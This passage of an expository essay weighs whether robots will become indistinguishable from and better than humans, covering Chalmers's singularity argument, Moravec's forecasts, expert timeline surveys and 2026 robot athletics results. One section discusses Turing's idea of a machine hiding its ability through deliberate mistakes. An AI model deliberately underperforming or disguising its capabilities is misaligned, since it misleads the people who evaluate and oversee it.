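Mori's uncanny valley curve is a hypothesis about how people feel about robots, not how well they can tell them from humans. People can tell at once that a toy robot is a machine, and they like it anyway. The prosthetic hand becomes eerie when people realize it is artificial. A robot that nobody could tell from a human would be past the valley, but before that point each improvement in its looks might make people like it less.

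This gives manufacturers a reason to stop before their robots look fully human. Mori said he did not want to build a robot on the far side of the uncanny valley, and he spoke warmly of Honda's Asimo, which nobody would mistake for a person. If most companies feel the same way, robots might surpass people at many things without ever looking like them.

### Forged banknotes and rare failures

Even if a robot passed a demanding test, it would not follow that the robot is the same as a human. A shopkeeper cannot tell a good forged banknote from a real one, but an ultraviolet lamp may expose it. Better tests can reveal differences like this, but no examination of the note itself could expose an atom-for-atom copy. The copy would still be a forgery, because a banknote is genuine only if a central bank issued it. If anything about being human depends on origin in this way, no test of behaviour or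 anatomy could show that a robot has it.

Being indistinguishable is also logically different from being the same. If A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. But a person may be unable to tell one shade of paint from a second, or the second from a third, and still see that the first differs from the third. Similarly, the last robot in a series could differ greatly from the first, even if each was indistinguishable from the one before it.

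A more practical problem is that a robot can pass for human without being as able as one. Imagine a care robot that drops a patient once in 1,000 lifts, and a nurse who does so once in 100,000. An inspector who watches the robot perform 100 lifts has a 90% chance of seeing no accident, and in that case would have no grounds for preferring the nurse. On a ward with 50 lifts a day, the robot would drop a patient about every three weeks, and the nurse about once every five and a half years. The inspector would have to watch about 3,000 lifts without an accident to be 95% confident that the robot's failure rate was below one in 1,000.

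Short demonstrations have the same weakness. Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) describes a significant gap between performing a household chore on video and doing it reliably in the real world. Jonathan Hurst, a cofounder of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, told the site that a human shape makes this worse, because people who see a humanoid dance assume it can do other things that dancers can, whereas a robot arm doing the same dance just looks fun. IRON, for example, walked well enough to start a rumour, but Live Science's *Chinese company's new humanoid robot moves so smoothly* describes it as unlikely to fold laundry soon.

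Failing the Turing test does not show that a machine is less able than a human. Turing noted that a man who tried to pass for a machine would do very badly, because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. He considered it a strong objection to his test that a machine might lose because it thinks differently from a human, but he answered that the objection would not matter if a machine won anyway.

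### Hiding an advantage

Taken literally, the forecast that robots will be both indistinguishable from people and better than them at everything contradicts itself. If a robot is observably better at something, a test of that ability will distinguish it from a person. For example, a runner who finishes a marathon in an hour is not human.

Turing saw that an interrogator could unmask a machine by its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic, so he proposed that the machine should make deliberate mistakes. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about thirty seconds the answer comes back as 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing does not comment on the error, which is the sort of slip a person makes when carrying a digit.

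Designers already handicap some machines in this way. The language model in Hriscu and colleagues' experiment waited one second plus about 0.3 seconds per character before it answered, to imitate human typing, so a 60-character reply took about 19 seconds. The delay may have been too long, because participants cited slow responses 53 times when the AI was in control and 37 times when a person was.

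The forecast is consistent if it means that a robot could choose either to pass for human or to outperform humans. Being indistinguishable from a human would then be one of the robot's abilities rather than a permanent condition. Similarly, a concert pianist can choose to play like a beginner.

Yet people who are better at something cannot always imitate those who are worse. Many adults would struggle to forge a seven-year-old's diary, though they write far better than any seven-year-old, because they would have to know which mistakes to make. Turing thought that a machine with a fault might give itself away by choosing the wrong kind of mistake. GPT-4.5 can recall more facts than any of the people it competed with, but it was judged to be the human only 36% of the time until the researchers told it what sort of person to be. Passing for human is therefore a separate skill, which a robot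 could lack even if it surpassed people at everything else.

The consistent version also works only on the lower rungs of Harnad's ladder. A robot can choose to lift less than it is able to, or to take thirty seconds over a sum, but a physical examination would still show that it has no blood, and an X-ray would reveal the steel joints and electric motors that make it much stronger than any person. A robot on the top rung is physically identical to a human, so it would have human muscles, a human brain and human limits. No robot could therefore pass every physical examination and also be better than people in every respect. The forecast has to be about behaviour, and about a robot that people could still identify by looking inside it.

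## From matching humans to exceeding them

Even if robots come to match people, it does not follow that they will surpass them. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a careful argument for this further step. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divided Good's reasoning about an intelligence explosion into three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
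3. Soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers allowed centuries for premise 1 and decades for each of the others. He also made an exception for "defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a ban on research, which would keep intelligent systems from using their ability to create more intelligent ones. He measured intelligence purely by behaviour, so the argument works whether or not the machines are conscious. But the argument covers only minds, and to surpass humans in every respect a robot also needs a body that can do what human bodies do.

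### Can a machine reach the human level?

Chalmers gave two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain seems to be a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws. If people learn to simulate those parts closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves, they will have built a human-level AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do the same much faster, unless evolution needed an enormous amount of luck or a history too complex to repeat.

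A simulated brain would need a body to make a cup of coffee. In *Will computers ever become more intelligent than humans?*, lecture notes for a 2018 philosophy course at the University of Notre Dame, Jeff Speaks found it hard to believe that a body with human physical abilities was impossible in principle, though he thought the robotics of the day was nowhere near one. Failing to think of an obstacle is weak evidence that there is none. Chalmers's point about evolution is a better reason to think such a body is possible, because evolution produced hands as well as brains.

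Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reject premise 1. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argued that no mathematical model can capture how people behave in conversation. They concluded that, since computers can only run mathematical models, no computer could converse as people do, and so none could have general intelligence. Language models have since made this version of the argument hard to defend, at least for short conversations. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith compared machines to weather forecasts, which reproduce the weather only in part.

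Landgrebe and Smith's latest statement, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), is more general. It describes people and their surroundings as complex systems, which keep evolving, exchange energy with their environment and never settle into a fixed set of possible states. They think the mind is entirely physical, but they argue that nobody can obtain the equations and starting conditions needed to model such a system, so more computing power would not help. Simulating a brain exactly, for instance, would require specifying the state of about 10^26 particles.

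The objection's main mathematical claim is that these systems are not ergodic. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over many cases. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a gamble in which the average over many players is a poor guide to what will happen to one player. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over many players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, but a player who wins half the time loses about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95.

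A machine learning program that does well on past examples is only sure to do well on future ones if both come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because new situations keep arising that differ from anything in the training data.

This is a good reason to expect robots to fail in unfamiliar situations, but it does not show that they cannot match people, because matching a person's performance does not require a model of their brain. According to Speaks, AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and then won 28 of 100 games against the leading chess engine without losing any. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that chess has fixed rules and so is not the kind of open situation they mean. Traffic is much closer to one. Moravec noted in Scientific American that several driverless cars coped with half a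 day of urban traffic in 2007, and their designers had not modelled any driver's brain.

People also have to act in a changing world on what they learned from the past. They often get it wrong, and a robot only has to do as well as they do. Even in the gamble, a player can do well with a sensible strategy and without forecasting the next result. If they stake a quarter of their wealth each round and win half the time, they gain about 0.6% a round (√(1.125 × 0.9) ≈ 1.006). Landgrebe and Smith are right that real complex systems are much harder than this, but they are harder for people too.

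Another objection is that an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one possible course of events, and so could not predict an open environment. But a human life is also only one course of events, so a machine that behaved like one particular person would already have reached human level.

Their strongest remaining position is that a living organism can cope with open situations because it is a complex system, and a computer program is not. Even if this is right, evolution produced such organisms without a mathematical model of them, so it is not obvious why engineers would need one. Chalmers made a similar reply to critics who argue from Gödel's theorem or the nature of human skill. His argument does not require the artificial system to be a digital computer.

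Landgrebe and Smith also argue that test scores exaggerate what AI can do. OpenAI audited 138 programming problems that a strong model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found signs that models had seen some of the answers during training, which would inflate their scores. However, some of the flawed tests rejected correct programs, which makes a model look worse than it is.

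### Is the human level a stopping point?

Premise 2 depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He noted that biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better would not produce more intelligent children. Programming and machine learning seem extendible, since developers can usually improve a program or train it for longer.

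Brain simulation is a doubtful case because making an accurate simulation more accurate does not make it more intelligent than the original brain. So the method that best supports premise 1 supports premise 2 only indirectly. Chalmers thought a simulated brain could still help, because people could run it faster, modify it or study it to learn how thinking works.

He also saw little reason to believe that humans are as intelligent as anything can be, or that no easy path leads from systems like us to better ones. The second possibility is more plausible for bodies. If Moravec was right that evolution has refined movement for far longer than reasoning, people are probably much closer to the best possible walker than to the best possible calculator. But engineers can use steel, wheels and mains power, whereas evolution was limited to tissue that can grow.

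Machines also have advantages that do not depend on better design:

- **Copying.** When one robot has learned to repair a pump, its owner can install the skill in every robot with a similar body. Each human apprentice has to learn it again.
- **Speed.** A program can run faster on a faster processor. Neurons offer no such upgrade.
- **Shared learning.** If 1,000 robots practise for a day and pool their records, each can draw on 2.7 years of practice.
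- **Replaceable parts.** A mechanic can replace a worn knee overnight, or fit a different hand for a different job.

These advantages make it very likely that a robot that reached human level would go on to exceed it. Even a pocket calculator is better than people at arithmetic, so a robot that matched people at everything else would already be ahead of them overall. Matching people at everything would be harder than surpassing them afterwards.

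It is less clear how far robots could exceed human ability, because bodies have limits that programs do not, including their energy supply. A person runs on about 100 watts averaged over a day. A robot that draws 500 watts from a two-kilowatt-hour battery has to stop after four hours, and a larger battery would add weight.

Heat causes a similar problem. An electric motor holding a heavy box in place does no mechanical work on the box, but it keeps drawing current and getting hotter. Eventually the robot must put the box down, unless it has a brake or a cooling system. Materials also limit a robot's size. Doubling every dimension of a robot makes it eight times as heavy, but the cross-sectional area of its legs only quadruples, so the stress on them doubles.

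Machines also wear out. Replaceable parts help, but a gear can't mend itself the way skin and bone do. That difference could matter a lot for a robot that works alone on a remote site.

None of these limits lies at the human level. Forklifts have lifted more than people can for a century, and a robot that stays in one place can run on mains power. The limits mostly make it hard to combine abilities in one body, so they are a much bigger problem for the single-robot claim than for the fleet claim.

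Physical trials may slow progress the most. A robot can rehearse in a simulation at many times normal speed, but the simulation may not accurately reproduce how a wet plate slips, so someone still has to test the robot on wet plates. A faster processor doesn't shorten the time rice takes to boil in a cooking trial. To check directly that a gearbox lasts 20,000 hours, engineers have to run it for more than two years, though harsher tests can give earlier clues.

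Trials also supply the data that robots learn from. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) calls the slow, expensive collection of this data a significant bottleneck. It contrasts a language model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words, with a large shared robot collection of about a million episodes. An episode contains much more information than a token, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, people had already written the text for other reasons, whereas someone usually has to record robot data deliberately.

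### Does improvement continue?

Premise 3 depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence more than doubles after eight generations and keeps growing.

Chalmers thought that denying this thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. If a 10% gain in intelligence led to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the improvements would continue forever, but intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above where it started (1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21), so there would be no explosion.

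Nobody knows which pattern is closer to the truth. Chalmers observed elsewhere in his argument that every method in AI had gone through optimistic predictions followed by disappointment. Speaks's notes quote Chalmers's reply to the worry about diminishing returns: small differences in design ability among humans seem to make large differences to what they design. This is suggestive, but people like Turing also built on other people's work, so it is hard to tell how much of the result came from their intelligence.

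Faster machines could also design their successors sooner. In Chalmers's example, a machine takes two years to design a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. That successor designs the next machine in one year, the next takes six months, and so on, so that after four years there have been infinitely many generations. He acknowledged that physics rules this out, but thought speed and intelligence might still far exceed the human level.

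Even before robots reach any physical limit, the time needed to build and test them would slow the progress in this example. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that a new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China, and usually two years or more in the West. If each generation needs six months for building and testing on top of the design time, ten generations take about nine years instead of just under four. Each later generation still takes at least six months, however quickly it is designed. Improvements to the software alone could be much faster.

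Chalmers's argument can also work without a single scale of intelligence. He replaced the scale with a capacity that improves itself, such as programming, and asked which other capacities would improve along with it. He thought science was a more plausible candidate than happiness. For robots, the question is whether better programming leads to better hands. An AI without hands could design better robot hands, or write a better program for controlling them, as long as somebody could build and test the result. Chalmers allowed for this by distinguishing between having a capacity and being able to create systems that have it.

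The philosopher Alfred Nordmann did not believe that technology was accelerating. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he compared his own life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and computers. He thought the inventions of his own lifetime had changed people's lives much less. One person's choice of inventions can't settle whether technology is accelerating, and he was writing long before language models. Premise 3 does not depend on past acceleration, because it describes what would happen once machines could do the designing.

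Nordmann was more convincing when he objected to applying the growth curve of computer chips to quite different technologies. In 2002 a person could send a computer two bits a minute by thought alone. By 2006 the rate was 40 bits, or five letters, and enthusiasts expected it to overtake speech by 2020. A twentyfold increase every four years would have given 40,000 letters a minute by 2018, which nobody has come near. Nordmann argued that the user has to concentrate hard to send each bit, and faster chips do not remove that effort.

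In *Rise of the humanbot* (2017), the complex-systems researcher Ricard Solé also suggests that evolutionary and structural constraints might prevent most of the promised breakthroughs, including intelligent machines. But the paper is about the bonds people form with companion robots and does not explain what those constraints are, so it is hard to give the suggestion much weight.

Cost is a more concrete problem. Computing became cheap because engineers kept making transistors smaller without losing function, but a smaller robot leg cannot carry the same load. Fortune (2026) reports Bank of America's estimate that the parts for a Chinese humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025 and will cost less than $17,000 by 2030. The same money would then buy roughly twice as much robot after five years, compared with 32 times as much computing power when the amount per dollar doubled every year, as Moravec said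 it did in the 1990s.

Robot prices can fall faster than that. Chinese makers of four-legged robots have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, according to Denain and Rivière, and the cheapest models now cost about $1,600. This probably comes from competition and a shift to simpler machines, which companies cannot repeat indefinitely.

The world also makes few humanoids so far. Denain and Rivière put 2025 production at about 16,000, most of them for research or marketing because they could do little useful work. Existing factories make enough precision gearboxes, which let a small motor move a heavy limb, for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière considered production of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. They did not count capable robots helping to build more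 robots, which might speed up production considerably after the first few years.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks expects an even slower change. He writes that technologies that reshaped the world economy, from sailing ships to shipping containers, each took more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use to do so. That is a useful warning about predictions of mass unemployment, but it is less relevant to the claim about ability, because a single robot that outperformed everybody would make that claim true even if it were too expensive to build another.

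### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Moravec was the writer who tried hardest to put a number on human-level computing. He started from the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it fairly well. It detects edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image, roughly ten times a second in each. From his experience with robot vision, Moravec knew that an efficient program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection. The calculation is then simple:

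1,000,000 regions × 10 detections a second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second.

The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuitry. Multiplying the estimated 1 billion instructions a second needed to match the retina by 75,000 gives 75 trillion, which Moravec rounded up to 100 trillion.

Chips have passed this mark. Nvidia rated its V100 data-centre chip, announced in 2017, at up to 125 trillion operations a second, and Jetson Thor, a computer for robots that went on sale in 2025, at about 2,000 trillion. These operations are simple arithmetic on low-precision numbers, and each does less than one of Moravec's instructions, so the true margin is less than twentyfold. Even so, a robot can now carry roughly the computing power that he thought a human mind would need.

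Robots have not reached human ability, so the forecast was wrong or incomplete. Its estimate of the brain's computing power could be too low. Weight is a crude way to compare nervous tissue, and a gram of cortex may do far more computation than a gram of retina. If it does 1,000 times as much, a robot's computer is still far less powerful than the brain.

A more likely explanation for much of the gap is that computing power was never enough without the right software and training data. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that software was the bigger bottleneck, so he distrusted forecasts based on hardware. Language models support his view. They run on the same kinds of chip as robots, and they became fluent after developers trained them on trillions of words. Robot developers have no comparable dataset for handling objects.

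Moravec's test was whether robots would still lack some human or animal skill after computers had matched the brain. By his estimates, computers have now done so, and the test has begun. Missing data and clumsy robot hands could also explain why robots still fail at some tasks, so these failures do not yet show that brains contain something computers lack. But a lack of computing power becomes a less convincing explanation with each year that chips improve and robots still cannot do some ordinary task. Moravec did not expect the rest of a robot's hardware to be the problem, since he thought mechanical arms were already adequate for manual work.

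### His forecasts, checked by date

Moravec expected robots to go through four generations, which he compared to a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human. His 1999 book spaced them a decade apart, and his later Scientific American article kept the dates for the lizard and the human. He measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

| Generation | Date | Power (MIPS) | Expected ability | Position in late 2026 |
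|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 2010 | 20,000 | Almost any simple chore, once programmed | Missed: separate machines do a few of the chores |
| Mouse | 2020 | 100,000 | Adapts and learns from success and failure | Partly right: robots learn this way, but mostly narrow tasks |
| Monkey | 2030 | 5 million | Learns by rehearsing in simulation, explains its actions | Not yet due, though both abilities exist |
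| Human | 2040 | 100 million | Reasons abstractly and generalises | Not yet due, though programs without bodies reason well |

The first forecast failed. Moravec expected that by 2010 a single person-sized machine could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. Companies now sell tens of millions of wheeled robots a year, but most are vacuum cleaners. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, pointed out in Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* that humanoids can outrun people over a half marathon but still cannot tie a sneaker or chop vegetables.

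Moravec was wrong about the order of progress as well as the date. He expected each generation of robots to build on the one before, so that reasoning would come last, in a robot that could already clean a house. He gave the example of a third-generation robot that could explain why there were candles on the table: its owner liked candlelit dinners, and it liked to please its owner. A language model can produce that explanation today, but setting the table remains harder for a robot.

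The 2040 forecast is hard to judge from his record. His forecast for chores was at least 16 years too early, which suggests that 2040 is too early as well. But the abilities he expected last came sooner than he predicted, and they may help robots gain the ones they still lack.

### What experts expect

The closest thing to a survey on the full claim is one from 2023, in which AI Impacts, a research group, asked more than 2,700 AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median answer was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treats the 2023 survey as the most recent large one on this question.

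The spread around the median is very wide. AI Impacts' reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combines the answers about tasks with those about occupations, which gave much later dates. The result is a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. On this estimate, it will probably be feasible this century, but the date is very uncertain.

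The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer panel's forecasts for only part of the claim. In April and May 2026, the panel considered AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065.

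The date assumes that the event happens at all, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40% (80% of 50%). That chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This is later than the earlier survey's 2047, even though the task is easier because it excludes physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person. Different experts answered different questions, but the mismatch is another reason not to take either date very seriously.

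The panel may also have been too cautious. Its median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the research group METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on this measure. By December, models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though not necessarily with 80% reliability.

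Forecasts from volunteers tend to be earlier. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2033 in February 2026 for a definition of general AI that includes robotic abilities. That was two years later than its median a year before. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030, but it covers only cognitive tasks, and its respondents chose to take part in a survey about AI progress.

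Roboticists seem to be more doubtful. At a conference in China, about 3,000 people watched a debate on whether humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050. Goldberg told Nautilus that 80% voted no before the debate and 90% at the end. He thought the technology wasn't ready yet, but he credited the change in the vote mainly to the point that American unemployment had stayed roughly constant through a century of inventions. The vote was therefore partly about economics. Robots could be better than people at most jobs in 2050 and still not have replaced them, because the robots were too expensive, there were too few of them, or customers preferred to deal with a person.

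## Measurable abilities and where robots stand

In late 2026 robots can outrun the fastest people in the world, but no robot can reliably do a family's laundry. The running results come mainly from the second World Humanoid Robot Games, held at Beijing's Olympic speed skating oval from 22 to 26 August. Teams from 16 countries entered 2,056 robots in 51 events, including sprinting, football, kickboxing and household chores.

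### Running and jumping

The table compares the best robot results of 2025 and 2026 with the men's world records. The robots' track and jumping marks come from People's Daily's *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026). Robots ran the half marathon at a separate event, on a road course in Beijing each April.

| Event | Best robot, 2025 | Best robot, 2026 | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|---|
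| 100 m | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 m | 1 min 28.03 s | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 m | 6 min 34.40 s | 2 min 21.64 s | 3 min 26 s |
| High jump | 0.96 m, standing | 3.40 m, standing | 2.45 m, with a run-up |
| Half marathon | 2 h 40 min | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s |

Tiangong Ultra, a humanoid from the Beijing company X-Humanoid, won both the 100 and 400 metres. Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026) gives the best 100-metre time of 2025 as "over 12 seconds", but 21.50 seconds is more consistent with that year's 400-metre winner, which averaged 22 seconds per 100 metres. The table uses the half-marathon record that stood on the day of the robot race. Yomif Kejelcha of Ethiopia has since run 56:51, according to World Athletics' *Kejelcha regains world half marathon record with 56:51 in Buenos Aires* (2026).

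In the high jump, the robots started from a standstill, while the human record allows a run-up, according to Xinhua's *Beyond new records, China's humanoid robots better integrate into life* (2026). A run-up helps people jump higher, so the robots' lead under equal conditions would probably be larger than the 95 centimetres in the table.

On the track, the robots' lead grows with distance. The winning robots' times were 10% below the human record over 100 metres, 11% below over 400 and 31% below over 1,500. The 1,500-metre winner averaged 10.6 metres a second, slightly faster than the 400-metre winner. People slow down a lot over 1,500 metres because their muscles tire. Electric motors don't tire that way, but they do overheat. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American (*A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human*, 2026) that cooling is the bottleneck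 over long distances. The half-marathon winner, Lightning, from the Chinese phone company Honor, used a liquid cooling system adapted from the company's phones.

None of these marks is an official record, because the robots competed in their own categories and under their own conditions, as Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* points out. Some of those conditions would be impossible for a human athlete. Honor, for example, lengthened its robot's legs by 10 centimetres to 1.05 metres before the Games, according to Popa (2026) in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*. Operators steered many of the 2025 robots by remote control, while in most 2026 events the robots navigated by themselves, so the robots improved more over the year than their times show.

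Robots got the most help in the half marathon. They ran on a mapped and rehearsed course with support crews behind them, and only 38% of the entries ran without a remote pilot. BroBible (2026) adds that teams could swap batteries and engineers could step in at aid stations. About 12,000 people ran the same route in separate lanes, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026). A remote-controlled Lightning finished in 48:19, faster than the official winner, but the organisers multiplied remote-controlled times by 1.2. That made its result about 58 minutes, slower than the human record. BroBible reports that it had fallen just before the finish and needed people to pick it up.

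A two-legged machine had all this help, but it still covered 21 kilometres faster than any person has. Rodney Brooks called the race "a stupid publicity stunt", but he objected to what people infer from it and did not dispute the time.

### What a sprint time leaves out

A 100-metre time doesn't measure whether a robot can stop after the finish line, and many of the robots could not. *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (Global Times, 2026) describes an X-Humanoid robot that ran the distance in 9.39 seconds on the opening day, then lost its balance and crashed into the buffer wall. *The humanoid robot 'Olympics' is as ridiculous as it is impressive* (Randolph, 2026) reports that most of that day's sprinters hit the padded wall and that one caught fire.

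In such a crash, a 60-kilogram robot moving at Tiangong Ultra's average speed of 11.6 metres a second carries about 4,000 joules, roughly five times what an 80-kilogram robot releases when it topples over. A human sprinter slows down over perhaps 30 metres. Stopping within half a metre of padding takes 60 times the average force, and a corridor with people in it would have no padding.

The 100 metres is a useful contest for people because the runners can all see the track, stay in lane and stop, so the race can compare them on speed alone. A robot may lack any of those other abilities, so we learn much less about it from the same finishing time.

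Brooks has made a similar point for years. He said that seeing a robot perform well at one thing "fools us into thinking that it has the same general competence" as a person. One can reasonably guess from a man's half-marathon time that he can also cross a busy street, but a robot's ability to do so has to be tested separately.

If four robots each matched the best robot sprint of 8.64 seconds for 100 metres, they would finish a relay in about 35 seconds, ahead of the human record of 36.84. The only robot team to complete the race took 4 minutes 11.44 seconds, about seven times as long. A team member told People's Daily that passing the baton was one of the biggest challenges, because large robots following preset paths at high speed could easily collide on a track 2.1 metres wide. People, by contrast, run a relay faster than four separate sprints, because three of the four runners start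 their legs already moving.

A record also leaves out how often a robot fails, because it counts only the best run. Xinhua reports that falls and collisions happened at the Games. However, *Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes the 400-metre winner tripping over a fallen rival, recovering its balance and still beating the human record. A robot that could only replay a fixed movement would have fallen. Randolph also mentions a humanoid that successfully played tennis against a person, whose shots it could not know in advance.

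Stopping, recovering and handing over a baton can all be measured. Organisers could easily require sprinters to halt within 30 metres of the line, and engineers would probably learn to meet the requirement. The sprint shows that sports evolved to rank people, and that somebody has to choose more measures before ranking robots against them.

### Good parts and a poor whole

Robots can have trouble staying upright even though their motors are far more powerful than muscle. Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024) tried to explain this in *Why animals can outrun robots*. They compared running animals and robots on range (how far they can go on their own), agility (speed, jumping and turning) and robustness (how well they keep going when the ground changes or something breaks). Animals of every size were ahead of robots on all three.

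Burden and colleagues compared five groups of parts and found that robots' parts were mostly no worse, so inferior parts are probably not the main explanation.

- **Power.** Body fat holds about 50 times as much useful energy per kilogram as a battery, a clear win for animals. But batteries deliver their energy faster.
- **Frame.** Carbon fibre is three to five times as stiff as bone for its weight, and about ten times as strong.
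- **Actuation.** Electric motors produce at least ten times as much power per kilogram as muscle. Muscle has more turning force than a motor without gears, but suitable gearing closes the gap.
- **Sensing.** Cameras are about as sensitive as eyes. However, a person has roughly 250,000 touch and stretch receptors, and a robot usually has only a handful of sensors.
- **Control.** Signals travel at least 1,000 times faster through a network cable than through nerves, relative to the time a stride takes. Brains have far more neurons than the artificial circuits that imitate them.

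Burden and colleagues then imagined a cyborg with the best part of each kind, such as a carbon-fibre skeleton with muscles that burn fat. They suspected that engineers still could not make it run as well as an animal, and by elimination they blamed a lack of knowledge about how to combine the parts well. This is the weakest step in their argument, because nobody has built the cyborg, and the animals' lead in energy storage and touch might explain more than they allowed.

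Combining parts is hard because every change to one part alters what the others should be. A stronger motor at the ankle, for example, helps a robot push off, but it also makes the foot heavier, so the robot loses more energy each time the foot hits the ground. There are far too many combinations to try them all, and engineers have few agreed measures of agility or robustness for judging whether a new combination is better.

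The 2026 races support this diagnosis. The best 100-metre time fell by 60% in a year, and motors and batteries are unlikely to have improved nearly as much. Ding noted that the fastest robots had huge hip and knee motors, small arms, and very light shins and feet, which reduce the energy lost at each step. Alan Fern, who trains two-legged robots at Oregon State University, attributed the gains to "good old-fashioned engineering and investment" and saw no scientific advance in them. The parts also improved. Tiangong Ultra's technical director told Sun and colleagues that the robot's joints had gained torque and speed.

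The races partly overturned one of the paper's findings, because robots now run faster than humans on a prepared track. But people are slow for animals of their size. A racing greyhound averages about 60 kilometres an hour, compared with 42 for Tiangong Ultra over 100 metres. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) describes a similar gap in four-legged robots, whose motors surpass muscle in power density and peak torque but don't give them a matching lead in speed.

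The races did little to change how robots compare with people on range and robustness. In Burden and colleagues' review, the longest walk by a legged robot on one charge was Ranger's 65 kilometres in 31 hours. For its weight and the distance covered, Ranger used half as much energy as a walking person. But it needed a smooth track, where a small stone might have tripped it, and people carry enough energy in their bodies to keep walking long after its battery was empty. No robot at the Beijing half marathon ran on ground that was new to it. Fern said the scientifically interesting test would be to send one through a crowded market in a new location.

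Safety is a related problem. Jonathan Hurst's company, Agility Robotics, has spent much of the past two years getting its humanoid to work safely in a warehouse. In 2025 Brooks advised people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World*. Keeping that distance rules out tasks that require physical contact, such as helping someone out of bed.

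### Moravec's paradox after the races

Ding said that running a half marathon faster than a human is no harder for a robot than folding laundry, and he thought the race fooled people because they assume it must be harder. This is Moravec's paradox, except that Moravec's examples of tasks that are easy for machines were mental, such as calculation and chess, and running is one of the physical skills he expected to be difficult.

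His explanation was that evolution had spent hundreds of millions of years perfecting perception and movement. But if older abilities were harder for machines, robots should have learned to fold clothes before they learned to run, since animals ran long before any of them had hands. Instead, robots learned to run first. The amount of brain tissue devoted to an ability could explain this order better than its age, because much of the human brain's movement and touch areas serve the hands. But it would not explain why robots can run 21 kilometres on a closed road and cannot yet be trusted to walk through a market.

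Predictability seems to explain more. A running track is flat, hard and still, and the finish is always in the same place, so engineers can simulate it well and let a program practise there. Fern and Hurst had demonstrated this approach in 2021, when Cassie, a two-legged robot trained in simulation, ran five kilometres outdoors. Cassie was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and gets a reward for doing well. Chess is even more predictable, because its rules never change.

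Clothes, by contrast, are very hard for robots to handle. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, observes that a wooden block can rest on one of six sides, but a towel can bunch up in countless ways. Friction and stretch also make cloth hard to simulate accurately. On this account, the tasks that remain hard for robots are those whose conditions nobody can fix in advance, whether or not people find the tasks easy.

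### The problem of touch

Dexterity is the skilled handling of varied objects with hands or grippers, including recovery from slips. Robots have always been poor at it. Most robot hands in use are still suction cups or grippers with two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. Brooks says in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work.

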